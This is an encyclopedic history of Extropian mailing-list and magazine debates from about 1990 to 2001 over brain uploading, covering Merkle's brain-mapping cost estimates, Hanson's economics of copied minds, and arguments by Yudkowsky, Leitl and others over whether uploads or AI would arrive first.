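# Extropian debates over uploading, copying and the economics of emulated minds

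## The Extropians and the idea of uploading

The Extropians were a loose network of programmers, scientists, philosophy graduates and libertarians, mostly American, who wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. From about 1990 to the early 2000s, they argued about uploading in a magazine called *Extropy* and on an email list. Uploading meant scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Nobody could do this at the time, but the Extropians treated it as an engineering project and tried to work out what it would mean for personal identity, wages and the future of human values.

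Max More, a philosopher from Bristol in England, and Tom W. Bell published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. Bell coined the title. In a post to the Extropian email list as T0Morrow (1997), he recalled wanting a word for a movement towards greater information, the reverse of entropy, and rejecting "negentropy" because it already had a narrow technical definition. The magazine reached 17 issues by 1996. The email list began in 1991; according to More (1996), Perry Metzger started it and very soon handed it over to others. In 1992 the Extropy Institute, a non-profit body with More as its president, grew out of the magazine. It had held three conferences, the latest with 165 attendees, by the time More (1997) set out its mission in *Extropy Institute*.

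The list attracted several people who later became well known for work on AI and the long-term future, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who became an economist. The Institute's official principles included "Self-Ownership" and "Spontaneous Order", and More later estimated that many, perhaps most, of the people in the wider movement were broadly libertarian in those years. That background shows in Hanson's writing on uploads, where he reasons from loans, wages and contracts and discusses government mainly as something that might ban or tax uploads.

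### Why uploading looked feasible

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a short argument for uploading in a 1993 *Extropy* article, which More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*. He argued that the brain is a material object, that the laws of physics describe how material objects behave, and that a computer can model those laws. He concluded that a computer can model the behaviour of a brain.

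This argument supports conclusions only about behaviour. To conclude that a model that behaves like a person also has a mind, one needs a further premise. For most Extropians that premise was functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role among sensations, other mental states and actions. If functionalism is right, a pain or a belief needs some physical machinery, but that machinery need not be made of neurons. Critics sometimes accused uploaders of tacitly assuming a soul that can exist apart from the body. More replied, in the same collection, that a functionalist mind must always run on something physical, but that more than one kind of physical system would do.

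In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) did not try to settle whether a brain model would feel anything. Hanson wrote that the model must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original brain, and that many people will therefore believe it does. That is enough for questions about wages, because an employer pays for what a worker does, but somebody deciding whether to upload needs a better answer about whether the model would feel anything.

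Cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive them, made uploading a personal matter. The only methods Merkle knew of for describing a brain in enough detail would destroy it, and the courts would object to anyone doing that to a living person. Merkle therefore proposed to wait until the person was legally dead. Short-term memory would probably be lost by then, like a computer's volatile memory when the power fails, but Merkle expected the circuitry and long-term memories to last a while. Freezing would preserve them for the decades until scanning worked. The plan's weak point is the freezing, because Merkle's article assumes that a frozen brain keeps its fine structure in readable form. Hanson thought that many of the first uploads might well be cryonics patients, if permission to dissect their brains proved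 easier to get.

The remaining ingredient was nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described as machines that build things atom by atom. Such machines might make instruments small enough to inspect or replace single brain cells, and computers small enough to hold a mind. Hanson took design figures from Drexler's later technical work and supposed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory to run at ordinary human speed. Under those assumptions, a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could carry a brain running about 260 times faster than ours on about 16 watts. It would be hot enough to glow in air, but could live underwater to keep cool.

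### What an upload is

An upload is a working computer model of a particular person's brain, made by scanning it. Later writers call it an "emulation", or "em". Hanson broke the task into two parts. Researchers would first pick some small unit of the brain, such as a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells, and learn how signals from its neighbours change its internal state. They would then take apart one person's brain and record every unit, its current state and its connections. A computer running the unit models in that arrangement should respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain.

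In this scenario, uploading doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compared it to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding what it does, but would need that understanding to write an equivalent program from scratch. Designing an AI would be like writing the program from scratch. Much of the later argument about whether uploads or AI would come first depends on how far one trusts this comparison.

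Hanson thought that ordinary physics and biochemistry guarantee that a suitable model of each unit exists, because physical influences are finite and local and brain states survive small disturbances. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested an exception, in which non-local effects of quantum gravity play an important part in the brain, but Hanson found this extremely unlikely.

The harder question is how good the model must be. Any simulation will eventually drift from its original, because rounding errors grow and some physical events are random. Merkle pointed out that a living brain already tolerates temperature changes, cosmic rays, a beer and the death of tens of thousands of neurons, and nobody says that the person has died. If the simulation's errors are smaller than the effects of a night's sleep, he saw few grounds for calling the result a fake. Hanson expected that models which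 got some important detail wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Both can be right, because Merkle's comparison covers only random noise, which tends to average out, while a missing mechanism causes errors that keep pushing in the same direction.

Once an upload exists, its owner or operator can save it, transmit it and run it at different speeds. They can also start a second instance, or copy, from the same stored state, and almost everything peculiar about the debates comes from this possibility. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as they have different experiences.

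### Two ways to make one

Merkle and Hanson gave few details of destructive uploading, which takes the brain apart. The neuroscientist Randal Koene described how it might work in a chapter that More and Vita-More published two decades later. A machine cuts a preserved brain into extremely thin slices. An electron microscope photographs them at a resolution of up to 5 nanometres, or billionths of a metre, and software traces each nerve fibre and synapse through the stack of images. Researchers then look up each part's shape in a library that links shape to behaviour, and give that part the matching model.

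That matching step works only if shape determines function. If two synapses look the same but behave differently, pictures cannot distinguish them, and Koene wrote that it was not yet clear how often this happens. He wanted recordings of brain activity as well as pictures of structure, partly so that engineers could catch errors along the way instead of relying entirely on a single transformation.

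Gradual uploading replaces a living brain piece by piece while its owner stays awake. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the version the Extropians knew best. He first described it in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986), where a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and scans a clump of about 100 neurons without harming it. The surgeon writes a program that models the clump, runs it on a computer beside the operating table, and feeds it the same inputs the neurons receive. Tiny relays then let the patient switch between the clump and its simulation by pressing a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump.

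The better-known version comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, and *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) adapts it as an article. The surgeon works in layers. A hand covered in microscopic instruments rests on the surface of the brain, maps the top few millimetres and records the pulses passing between the neurons. The surgeon adjusts a simulation of that layer until its signals almost perfectly match those of the living tissue. While the patient holds down a test button, electrodes override the real neurons with the simulation's output. Once the patient is satisfied, the hand cuts away the redundant layer and moves a little deeper. At the end the skull is empty and the abandoned body dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient wakes in a new body without having lost their train of thought.

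The button makes the story persuasive, but it tests only whether the simulation sends the right signals. If it does, the rest of the brain will go on as before, and the patient will report no difference whether or not anything has been lost. Moravec believed that nothing had been. For readers too squeamish for the surgery, he described scanning the whole brain at once and building the new person "While-U-Wait". He called it a misconception that this quicker method would leave the real person behind in the old body.

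Moravec proposed uploading as a practical way for people to keep up with superintelligent machines. The 1986 essay presents mind transfer as a remedy for the "annoying certainty" that such machines will overtake human beings in every area, and *After Life* argues that a long life would lose its point if people spent it listening to the machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

### The record that survives

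The magazine took up the subject early. The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page, shows a review of *Mind Children* in the second issue, by Max T. O'Connor, as More was then called. Four later articles carried most of the argument:

- David Ross, "Persons, Programs, and Uploading Consciousness" (no. 9, 1992), imagined nanomachines that replace a person's neurons with artificial equivalents.
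- Hans Moravec, "Pigs in Cyberspace" (no. 10, 1993), warned that a human mind moved into a computer world would be clumsy beside AIs built for it.
- Ralph Merkle, "Uploading" (no. 11, 1993), estimated how much memory and computing speed a brain model would need.
- Robin Hanson, "If Uploads Come First" (no. 13, 1994), argued that cheap copying would push wages down even as total wealth rose.

Much less survives of the conversation around these articles. The email list was private for its first five years, and members needed the writer's permission to forward a message. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, concluded that anything valuable from that period was "essentially lost", because a public archive would require tracking down a great many people for their consent. In reply, More said that the policy was no secret, and that one reason for it had been to let members speak without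 their words getting back to an employer. A member looking back in June 2000, in a message headed *Re: PR disasters*, gave a similar reason, that people who feared being quoted would censor themselves. The member also guessed that some people on the list had quietly kept partial archives against the rules.

The public archive begins in July 1996, two years after Hanson's article came out. A searchable edition, announced in 2026 in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors from the original list, and its maker later added the list's successor. For the years before the archive, the best evidence that the list shaped the printed arguments is in acknowledgements. Hanson thanked More, Moravec, the cryptographer Hal Finney, the novelist Vernor Vinge and others for comments on drafts. He also credited earlier discussions with Merkle,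 Metzger and eight others, and added that many of those discussions had taken place on the list.

This skews the record in two ways. We can seldom tell who first thought of an argument that appeared in print before 1996. Early objections also survive mostly where an author chose to answer them, whereas the later threads preserve the objectors' own posts, which are often long and ill-tempered.

### What they disagreed about

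Three disputes recur in the articles and threads. The first was over whether uploads would arrive before human-level AI. Hanson thought this rather likely, while Moravec, whose uploading surgeon is itself a robot, pictured capable machines arriving first. The second, as Musick (1996) summed it up for the list, was over whether an upload is the person who went into the scanner or somebody new who only thinks so. The third was over what would happen to wages, wealth and human values once a trained worker could be copied for little more than the price of the hardware.

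## The case that uploads come first

Hanson put uploads before AI from the beginning. On 31 December 1990, while at NASA's Ames Research Center, he posted *Down and Out in Nanoland* (Hanson, 1990) to sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group about nanotechnology. The post divides the future into three ages. In the Replication age, nanotechnology makes wealth grow much faster than the population. In the Uploading age, it can take a human brain apart and rebuild the person in computer-like hardware. The AI age begins when artificial programs can compete with human minds, or when people understand minds well enough to merge or substantially change them. Most of the post concerns the Uploading age, in which Hanson expected cheap copying to leave most people near poverty.

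Hanson gave no real argument in the post that uploads would come first. He called this order his "baseline image" and concentrated on the economics. His only remark relevant to timing was that uploading requires understanding some low level of the brain but not the higher levels, and in 1994 he built an argument on that point.

### The argument of 1994

Hanson began by supposing that designing an intelligent system from scratch may be one of the hardest design tasks people ever attempt. In a footnote, he called this an impression from nine years of AI research and added that many AI researchers disagreed.

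If Hanson was right, computers might become as powerful as the brain long before anyone knew what to run on them. Programmers keep finding better uses for a machine well after its release, and Hanson wrote that those of 1994 could do much more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first users could. The first computers with the brain's power would therefore probably run programs much less capable than the brain's. He even thought the hardware of 1994 might be enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer, if someone could write it. Moravec also saw a gap between hardware and software. He expected hardware for full intelligence to be widely available in under fifty years, and then asked what would happen with the software.

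Uploading would avoid the need to write the missing software. A payroll program illustrates Hanson's comparison with porting. Suppose a company depends on an old program whose programmers have all left. An engineer who knows what each instruction does on the old machine can make a new machine do the same things, then copy the program across, bugs included, without learning how it calculates tax. In an upload, the models of single brain units correspond to the instructions, and the scan corresponds to the copied program.

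Unlike the engineer, a neuroscientist has no manual for the old machine and no file that copies exactly, and would have to discover the instructions by experiment and read the program out of preserved tissue. Both jobs are enormous, but neither requires anyone to design a mind. Hanson held to this point for decades, and in a later interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said again that one only needs to understand how each type of cell processes signals.

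Someone would also have to pay for uploading. Hanson assumed that without human-level AI, human work would stay valuable, however good specialised programs became. An upload could do that work, so investors could profit from making one. If AI came first, much of that profit would disappear. Hanson compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave the owner with hardly any reason to work. For the same reason, he expected the upload era to end once human-level AI ran on competitively priced hardware.

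### Merkle's plan for mapping a brain

For the scanning, Hanson referred readers to *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (Merkle 1989), a technical report written at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Merkle proposed to map every connection between cells in a human brain. He thought this would cost less than $1 billion within ten to twenty years, and he deliberately assumed no nanotechnology, only steady improvement in existing machines.

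In the plan, an automated cutter first slices the brain into about 70,000 sections, each one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick and roughly 14 by 18 centimetres across. The finest nerve fibres are a tenth of a micron wide, and Merkle wanted to see details a tenth of that size, or 10 nanometres. At that resolution a brain contains about 1.3 × 10^21 points. Because the sections are a hundred times thicker than the detail he wanted, an electron microscope has to view each one from about 300 angles so that a computer can reconstruct its interior, as a hospital CAT scanner does. To finish in three years, a thousand microscopes working in parallel must each record a patch a tenth of a millimetre square every 2.4 milliseconds while the section moves slowly past.

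Merkle costed most of the parts separately:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 electron microscopes | $500 million |
| Cutting and handling the sections | $7 million |
| Turning images into digital data | about $62 million |
| Storing the results | up to $200 million |
| Computing, at 1989 prices | $340 billion |
| Computing, after ten years | $3.4 billion |
| Computing, after twenty years | $34 million |

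The last three rows show how much the plan relied on cheaper computers. Merkle assumed that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold every decade. Even so, computing alone would exceed the budget at ten years, and the total would fall below $1 billion only well into the second decade.

Merkle acknowledged gaps in his plan and ended with a list of twenty assumptions. The largest sections anyone had made at this thickness measured 12 by 16 millimetres, and he needed sections more than ten times as long and as wide. Nobody had written software that could trace neurons through a stack of images automatically. Researchers had mapped the whole nervous system of a nematode worm, 338 cells by his count, but they had relied on people to do the tedious tracing. He recommended starting with something like a fruit fly, because the software would also work on larger brains.

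In September 1998, Peter McCluskey cited Merkle's plan on the Extropians list in reply to Yudkowsky, who had written that uploading needs nanotechnology so advanced that somebody would have destroyed the Earth with it first. McCluskey said that Merkle had a fairly convincing sketch that needed almost no technology beyond what already existed, and that the main missing ingredient was money. Money was missing, since even if computing costs had fallen at the rate Merkle assumed, the computing would still have cost about $5 billion that year. But the tracing software was missing too, and Merkle's estimate covered only mapping a brain, which falls short of the uploading that McCluskey and Yudkowsky were debating.

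### A wiring map and a running mind

Raw images of the whole brain would fill about 10^22 bits. Merkle therefore intended computers to analyse the images as they arrived and save only what he called a "stick figure" of each neuron. This would record the neuron's type, branches and connections, with an estimated strength for each synapse. At about 100 bits for each of 10^15 synapses, the record of the whole brain would take up 10^17 bits.

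To turn that wiring map into a running mind, somebody also has to know how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. Merkle said he was treating function "all too briefly" and that a proper discussion would double the length of the report. He had some grounds for hope. Most synapses in the cerebral cortex belong to one of two types that look different under the microscope, and in every case researchers had studied, one type excited the next cell and the other inhibited it. In sea snails, a particular synapse looked different in trained and untrained animals. Stains that bind to particular molecules could supply some of the information that appearance did not, though many of the stains he needed did not yet exist.

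The list took up this gap in July 2000. Bradbury (2000), in *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, thought that fine slicing and microscopy could read out the connections, which would be enough if the connections hold everything that matters. If the strength of a synapse also depends on its chemistry, the scanner must identify and measure the signalling chemicals too, which he thought was probably beyond the technology of the time but perhaps feasible in ten years or so. He estimated that the map would take up 5 terabytes and fit on a single disk drive by 2007. The 5-terabyte figure looks like a slip, because his own inputs, 6 × 10^13 connections at about 84 bits each, come to roughly 630 terabytes. With disk capacity doubling every year, as he assumed, the correction delays his date by about seven years.

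Finney thought that the shapes and positions of neurons would be useless without a nearly complete understanding of how they operate and change over time, and that science was still very far from one. He also argued that researchers would have to upload animals first, because it would be wrong to kill a person for an untested procedure. An uploaded rat can't say whether it feels well, so researchers would have to watch it run simulated mazes and eat simulated food, which means building a convincing body and world as well as a brain. The porting argument could still hold, but uploading would take a good deal of work that the payroll engineer doesn't face.

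### Throwing away the detail

Finney cited calculations by another list member, Billy Brown, that a low-level simulation of the brain, including every process inside every neuron, would take more computing power than is feasible without nanotechnology.

Hanson answered that the heavy simulation would be temporary. Researchers would first model each local part in great detail, to make sure they understood it. Once they could see which details affected its behaviour, they could drop the rest and run a simpler version that needed "many orders of magnitude" less computation. Hanson wrote the next day that evolution had happened upon neurons and used them "even though most of what happens in a neuron is irrelevant to the computation".

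Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of neurons, had given the list an example in April. The electrical pulse that a neuron sends down its fibre takes a lot of computation to simulate. Sandberg described a program that avoids this by playing back a "canned" pulse each time the neuron fires and calculating only what happens between pulses. But he also knew that the largest models of single neurons had about 100,000 compartments, and that a colleague's *simplified* model of one kind of synaptic change involved 30 to 40 chemicals.

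Brown accepted that most of the detail was irrelevant. But in *Upload Economics* (2000) he argued that researchers would have to untangle all of it before they could tell which parts to leave out, and that a premature shortcut would produce inaccurate simulations that didn't work. This is a dispute about how long the research takes, yet their dates hardly differed. Brown expected working brain simulations between 2030 and 2050, and Hanson thought science would know enough about the brain's dynamics in "thirty to fifty years or so", which gives the same two decades. They differed over what else would exist by then. Brown expected basic nanotechnology between 2010 and 2030 and thought sentient AI was plausible in the same period as uploads.

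Hanson's simplification is also limited to one small unit at a time, because he didn't assume that anyone would understand more than that. An engineer who knew what a whole region of the brain computes could replace it with a much more efficient program. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, scaled up from the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Estimates like this describe the efficient case. Hanson agreed in April 2000 that they were reasonable for a future in which people understand what every part computes, but thought them beside the point, since the whole purpose of uploading was to avoid needing that understanding. An upload may therefore need much more hardware than a well-designed AI of the same ability. Hanson's own 1994 figure for an upload was 10^15 instructions per second.

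### Hanson's forecasts in 2000

By 2000 Hanson was asking Sandberg for the number of neuron types, the scanning resolution required, the share of types that anyone had modelled, the computing power needed per neuron, and the cost of scanning. With rates of progress for the last three, one could estimate when uploading would become possible and how fast its price would fall. Hanson especially wanted to know whether the price could fall to $1,000 by 2100, or even by 2050.

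Sandberg guessed that there were about 1,000 functionally different types, and that a resolution of about one micron would be enough if the scanner could also identify the receptor molecules on the cells. That is a hundred times coarser than Merkle's figure, and it would be hard to reconcile with Merkle's point that the thinnest fibres are a tenth of a micron wide. Sandberg expected scanning costs to fall a good deal but gave no date for an upload.

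In July Hanson took the position that uploading did not require advanced nanotechnology, although the Uploading age in his 1990 post had depended on atom-by-atom assemblers to dismantle the brain. In a message that Charlie Stross quoted on 12 July, he argued that a scan of a single brain could be worth billions of dollars, because its owner could sell the work of so many copies. He cited the human genome as a precedent, since reading one genome was valuable enough that nobody had to wait for nanotechnology to do it. The next day Hanson wrote that a single upload, for less than $1 billion, was likely "well before advanced nanotech". Stross, later a well-known science-fiction novelist, suggested that later scans might be far cheaper. If human brains are variations on a few dozen basic patterns, after the first few dozen scans a machine would need to record only how each new brain differs from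 those patterns.

Hanson thought sentient AI was very unlikely to arrive before uploads, "being a vastly harder problem". Brown asked on what basis. He wrote that a machine didn't have to match the human mind to matter, because robots with the intelligence of an animal could automate almost all physical labour. Hanson again cited his nine years in AI research. He added that real animals already offered cheap intelligence, bodies included, yet few organisations managed to replace much human labour with them. Brown replied that animals, unlike computers, are hard to train. Brown had the stronger argument, because an employer who has trained one robot can copy its program to every other robot, much as Hanson proposed to do with uploads.

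### What has to be true

Hanson's order depends on several premises:

- Designing a mind takes longer than modelling neurons and scanning a brain. The direct support that Hanson gave for this was his experience in AI research.
- The brain divides into small units that researchers can model separately, and the models stay accurate when billions of them run together.
- A scan of preserved tissue captures everything that matters to how the person thinks and remembers, including any relevant chemistry.
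- Computers become fast enough for a unit-by-unit model before AI designers learn to do the same work with less.
- Brain research does not help AI designers to finish first. Merkle had expected detailed brain maps to influence AI, perhaps decisively, and thought that studying natural intelligence might be quicker than rediscovering its principles from scratch.
- Human work is still valuable enough to repay whoever funds the first upload.

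Bradbury questioned the last of these, suggesting that mass-produced software agents might already have taken away the uploads' economic advantage. Hanson conceded that a powerful enough AI could fill those jobs before the first upload arrived.

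## The case that AI comes first

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view, telling the Extropians list in June 1999 that uploading was "an order of magnitude more difficult than writing a mind from scratch". He expected to be running an AI on his pocket calculator a decade before anyone could upload. He intended to write a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, using each improvement to find the next until it passes human ability.

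Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to be easy to build. In September 1998, he wrote that somebody would have to work out what the brain does and how, and then deliberately program it into a computer. He considered neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, a last resort, because a mind made that way would be no easier to understand than a natural one. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) thought the job too big for any one project with realistic funding and proposed sharing it among volunteers, as the makers of Linux had done. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology, which he thought likely to destroy the world. He said that the target was not the most likely date.

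Yudkowsky gave his reasons for thinking uploading harder than building AI mostly in list posts. In *>H: Upgrading* (Yudkowsky 1999), he wrote that a brain moved to new hardware would probably run into all kinds of problems. Engineers might avoid them by simulating every neuron "down to the last decimal", but he guessed that this would take about a thousand times as much computing power as the thinking itself. He also argued that uploading required such advanced hardware and software that one person in a laboratory could use the same technology to write a seed AI.

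In July Yudkowsky went further, writing that if a single supercomputer could hold thousands of uploads, even crude methods would be enough to produce a superintelligence. For example, Douglas Lenat could rerun EURISKO, his old program that had done original work in game-playing and chip design. Yudkowsky also thought that nobody could make a faithful upload without help from a mind already beyond human level, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

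The argument from shared hardware is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on anybody's dates. But Hanson had never thought hardware was the obstacle. He expected computers as powerful as the brain to spend years running poor programs, and Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that AI needed only a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. To hold that view and still argue from hardware, Yudkowsky had to assume that uploading takes vastly more computing power than a well-designed mind, so much more that brute force could make up for bad design. His thousandfold figure suggests how large a surplus he had in mind, but it was a guess.

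### Yudkowsky's two clocks

Yudkowsky gave many of his dates in "CRNS", short for "Current-Rate No-Singularity time". He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than human. A CRNS date is the year in which a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present rate and no superhuman mind sped it up. In August 1999 he added a second scale, "NRNS", which counts from the development of nanotechnology, because he expected nanotechnology to make everything else happen much faster.

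| Technology | At the current rate | After the first nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2015 | – |
| AI | 2020 | no estimate |
| Uploading one person, as a huge project | 2040 | 4 years |
| Uploading kiosks in supermarkets | 2060 | 6 years |

Yudkowsky introduced a separate timeline for uploading under pressure from a list member who posted as den Otter. Den Otter hoped to be among the first people to upload and thought superhuman AI was too dangerous to build. On 1 August, Yudkowsky told him that AI was due in 2020 and uploading in 2040, and that the gap was too large for any amount of optimism or plotting to change the order. He cited *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, Merkle's 1989 proposal for mapping a brain, for the 2040 date, quoting it as "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040".

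Den Otter checked the report and couldn't find the quotation. Merkle had written that the job would take about a billion dollars and conventional technology that was ten to twenty years away, which meant 2009 at the latest. Den Otter also asked why uploading should take another 25 years after the first nanotechnology, when Yudkowsky expected almost everything Drexler had described to follow within a year. Den Otter guessed that uploading would arrive in 2020, about the same time as Yudkowsky's AI.

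Yudkowsky (1999) replied, "You're right. Interesting," in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*. He looked again and saw that Merkle was proposing a detailed wiring diagram, not an upload. He doubted that the diagram would preserve sentience or even basic computational ability, and thought it would mainly be a useful hint for AI researchers. He still thought he remembered a 2040 estimate for uploading without nanotechnology, but couldn't say where he had seen it.

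That left the 2040 date without a source. Merkle's dates couldn't replace it because they were for a map of the brain, not a working mind, so den Otter had not shown that uploading would come sooner. But four days earlier Yudkowsky had called the order of the two technologies unalterable, and the gap he was relying on depended partly on the 2040 date, which he could no longer trace.

His answer to den Otter's other question caused him more trouble. He explained that his 2040 date for uploading assumed no nanotechnology, and that with nanotechnology uploading would take four years. But he expected nanotechnology in 2015, which would put uploading in 2019, a year before his date for AI.

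Yudkowsky didn't remark on this, but he could have replied in two ways. First, nanotechnology would presumably speed up AI as well, and he had already said that anyone equipped to upload could write a seed AI. Second, he doubted that the world would get through those four years. He expected nanotechnological weapons three months after the first nanotechnology and expected no defence against them ever to follow, so the likely outcomes were war or dictatorship. The second reply is about who would survive to upload anybody, so it has no bearing on which task is harder.

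### Leitl's argument from idle hardware

Eugene Leitl, a list member in Munich, also expected AI first, but he thought it could be bred rather than designed. When another member, John Clark, suggested in July 1999 that uploading would be pretty straightforward once nanotechnology existed, Leitl disagreed in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI* (1999). To upload someone, he wrote, you must either preserve the brain with very little damage and then scan it destructively, or put between a million and a billion tiny machines to work inside a living skull. He thought breeding a superhuman AI would be much easier.

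Leitl gave the full argument in May 2001. Computer hardware improves much faster than people's ability to write software for it, so more and more of the world's computing power is wasted on "buggy, bloated" programs. He expected molecular electronics and faster networks to make the waste far worse. Eventually somebody would find an automatic way to evolve software that used the machines properly. A computer would generate many variants of a program, keep those that worked best, and repeat the process with variants of those. An AI evolved this way and released onto the network would have an enormous amount of unused capacity available to it.

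Hanson had started from the same observation in 1994, that hardware develops ahead of software, and concluded that idle hardware would be available to run a scanned brain. Leitl thought a scanned brain would use that hardware very inefficiently. The brain has no clean design that an engineer can extract and rewrite, so the first uploads would have to simulate neurons at a low level, which is slow and takes a lot of power. An evolved AI would fit its hardware closely, and Leitl expected it to be "many orders of magnitude" more efficient than an upload on the same machine.

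In an older post, *UPLOAD*, Leitl (1997) estimated the hardware an upload would need. Leitl assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each. If a computer updates every synapse a thousand times a second, and each update takes 100 operations, the whole brain needs 10^20 operations per second, which is 100,000 times Hanson's 1994 figure. Leitl also allowed 10^17 bits of storage, the same as Merkle. The storage alone would take 100 million of the densest memory chips then in laboratories, weigh 50 tons and draw 100 megawatts.

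Leitl never gave a matching number for the evolved AI. Moravec had estimated that about 10^14 instructions per second would do the brain's useful work, and an AI that needed only that much would have a millionfold advantage over an upload. But Leitl couldn't use this figure, because he thought Moravec's estimates were notoriously low, and an AI that needed more computing would have a smaller advantage. In October 1998, he had doubted that even 10,000 of the fastest processors of the day could act intelligently, however carefully they were programmed.

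Leitl also accepted that the upload's handicap might be temporary. Researchers could in principle find a more abstract description of what the neurons do and run that instead, much as Hanson proposed. But Leitl objected that researchers had very little idea how to do this and would take a long time to find out.

### Slow uploads and ordinary software

In the debate of July 2000, Hanson expected that if an upload came before human-level AI, its owner would profit from selling the work of many copies. Bradbury pointed out that the first upload would need a roomful of hardware and a great deal of electricity. He thought 10 to 15 years might pass before running one cost less than feeding a person. Until then it might be an interesting research tool, but he doubted that it would change the wider economy.

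An upload would also be slow. IBM was then planning Blue Gene, a supercomputer meant to perform about 10^15 operations per second. Bradbury thought that even a machine 100 times faster would run an upload slowly until researchers had found Hanson's simplifications. He imagined an advertisement inviting people to upload and watch the world grow 50 years older in one minute. The slowdown would be smaller with Leitl's figure of 10^20 operations per second, but Blue Gene would still take about ten weeks to simulate one minute of thought.

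Meanwhile, other software would keep improving, and mass-produced programs might take the work before uploads became cheap. The day after making this point, Bradbury argued from an investor's perspective that a company paying for a brain scan must believe human labour will still be expensive when the project finishes. He compared such a project to Iridium, a satellite telephone company that he thought had failed more because it misread its market than for technical reasons.

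Hanson had conceded within hours that a powerful enough AI might take over the work before anyone made an upload. He still thought sentient AI was very unlikely to come first, but the next day he restated his argument to make clear that it depended on uploads arriving before strong AI. His premise, as Bradbury quoted it, was that uploads would become cheap enough to undercut wages while human labour was still highly valued, "i.e., before strong AI". Strong AI here means software at or above the human level that was not scanned from a brain. Hanson asked his critics to attack the premise or the reasoning from it, or else accept the conclusion.

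Brown disputed the premise, expecting the research on neurons to take several decades. In the meantime, Brown argued, animal-level robots could take over physical labour and specialised programs could beat people at narrow problems. The main use left for an upload would be general-purpose decision-making, and Brown didn't think an owner could trust an enslaved upload with it.

David Blenkinsop (2000) took the idea further in *Return of the Robots*, imagining robots with neural networks that learn to recognise patterns. Teams of human teachers would intensively train a few of the best robots, and their owner would then copy the software widely. Because the expensive training happens only once and copies are cheap, the robots offer much the same profit as uploads. Engineers would still have to build a machine that learns as well as a person. Borrowing from the neurologist William Calvin, Blenkinsop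 suggested imitating the way a brain develops, which sounded easier to him than picking through "the immense, twisted 'library'" of an adult brain. He admitted that educating the robots could take a great deal of work.

### Building a mind without understanding it

In Hanson's comparison with porting, the only two routes are copying a mind without understanding it and understanding minds well enough to write one. Yudkowsky accepted this, and agreed that an AI's designer must understand how minds work. He differed from Hanson mainly in thinking that a good enough designer could reach that understanding soon. Hanson could cite his nine years in AI research and Yudkowsky could cite his own design, but neither had much evidence to show the other.

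Leitl's breeding is a third way, and a more serious threat to Hanson's argument. If evolution can produce a working mind that nobody understands, then AI has the same advantage that Hanson claimed for uploads. Evolution has already produced the human brain, but it took a long time. Merkle considered this in his 1989 report and put the time at 100 million years. A process a hundred thousand times faster would still take a thousand years.

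In October 2000, Leitl described how he would breed an AI. He would start with a network of simple units that store information and affect one another, some of them at a distance. An artificial genome would control how the network is wired at birth, how its connections change with experience, and which parts of the genome mutate and how often. The computer would vary the genome, test the resulting creatures and repeat until something worked. Leitl called this a preliminary recipe that would probably need several revisions. The method was plausible, but the list had no example of it producing anything close to an AI. Leitl knew of one researcher, Hugo de Garis, who was trying to evolve circuits to control a small robot, and he thought de Garis was far from guaranteed to succeed.

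### How much of the neuron matters

In April 2000, list member Paul Hughes cited a study in which a processor took almost an hour to simulate a single firing of one Purkinje cell, a large type of neuron. Hughes took this to mean that matching the brain would need enormous computing power. Brown replied that one could say the same of his old PC. Simulating the flow of electrons through its chip from first principles would take vast computing power, but any modern machine can easily do the work the chip does.

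Brown preferred to estimate the brain's computing power from the work it does. Moravec, like Merkle, had scaled up from the retina. He put its image processing at 1,000 million instructions per second, which gave 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Brown thought this was probably right to within a factor of 10 or 100. On this view, the complexity of neurons delays uploads but not AI, because only an upload has to reproduce what a particular set of neurons would do.

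Leitl agreed that uploads were hard, but he didn't think neuroscience supported the hope of replacing lots of circuitry with a few lines of code. "The brain isn't elegant, it's messy," he had told Brown in July 1999. He proposed testing this by uploading a nematode worm, for which he guessed that a cluster of about a thousand signal-processing chips would be enough. If a simplified model behaved like the worm, Hanson's plan to throw away most of the detail would look much better. If only a very detailed model worked, Brown's estimate of several decades would start to look optimistic.

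### Whether uploading needs nanotechnology

In 1998 Yudkowsky said that uploading required extremely advanced nanotechnology, but by August 1999, after rereading Merkle, he said that it required "either a huge lab or nanotechnology". He still thought that Luddites would do more damage to uploading than to AI, because somebody could at least try to run an AI across a network of home computers using encryption, while nobody could hide a huge uploading lab.

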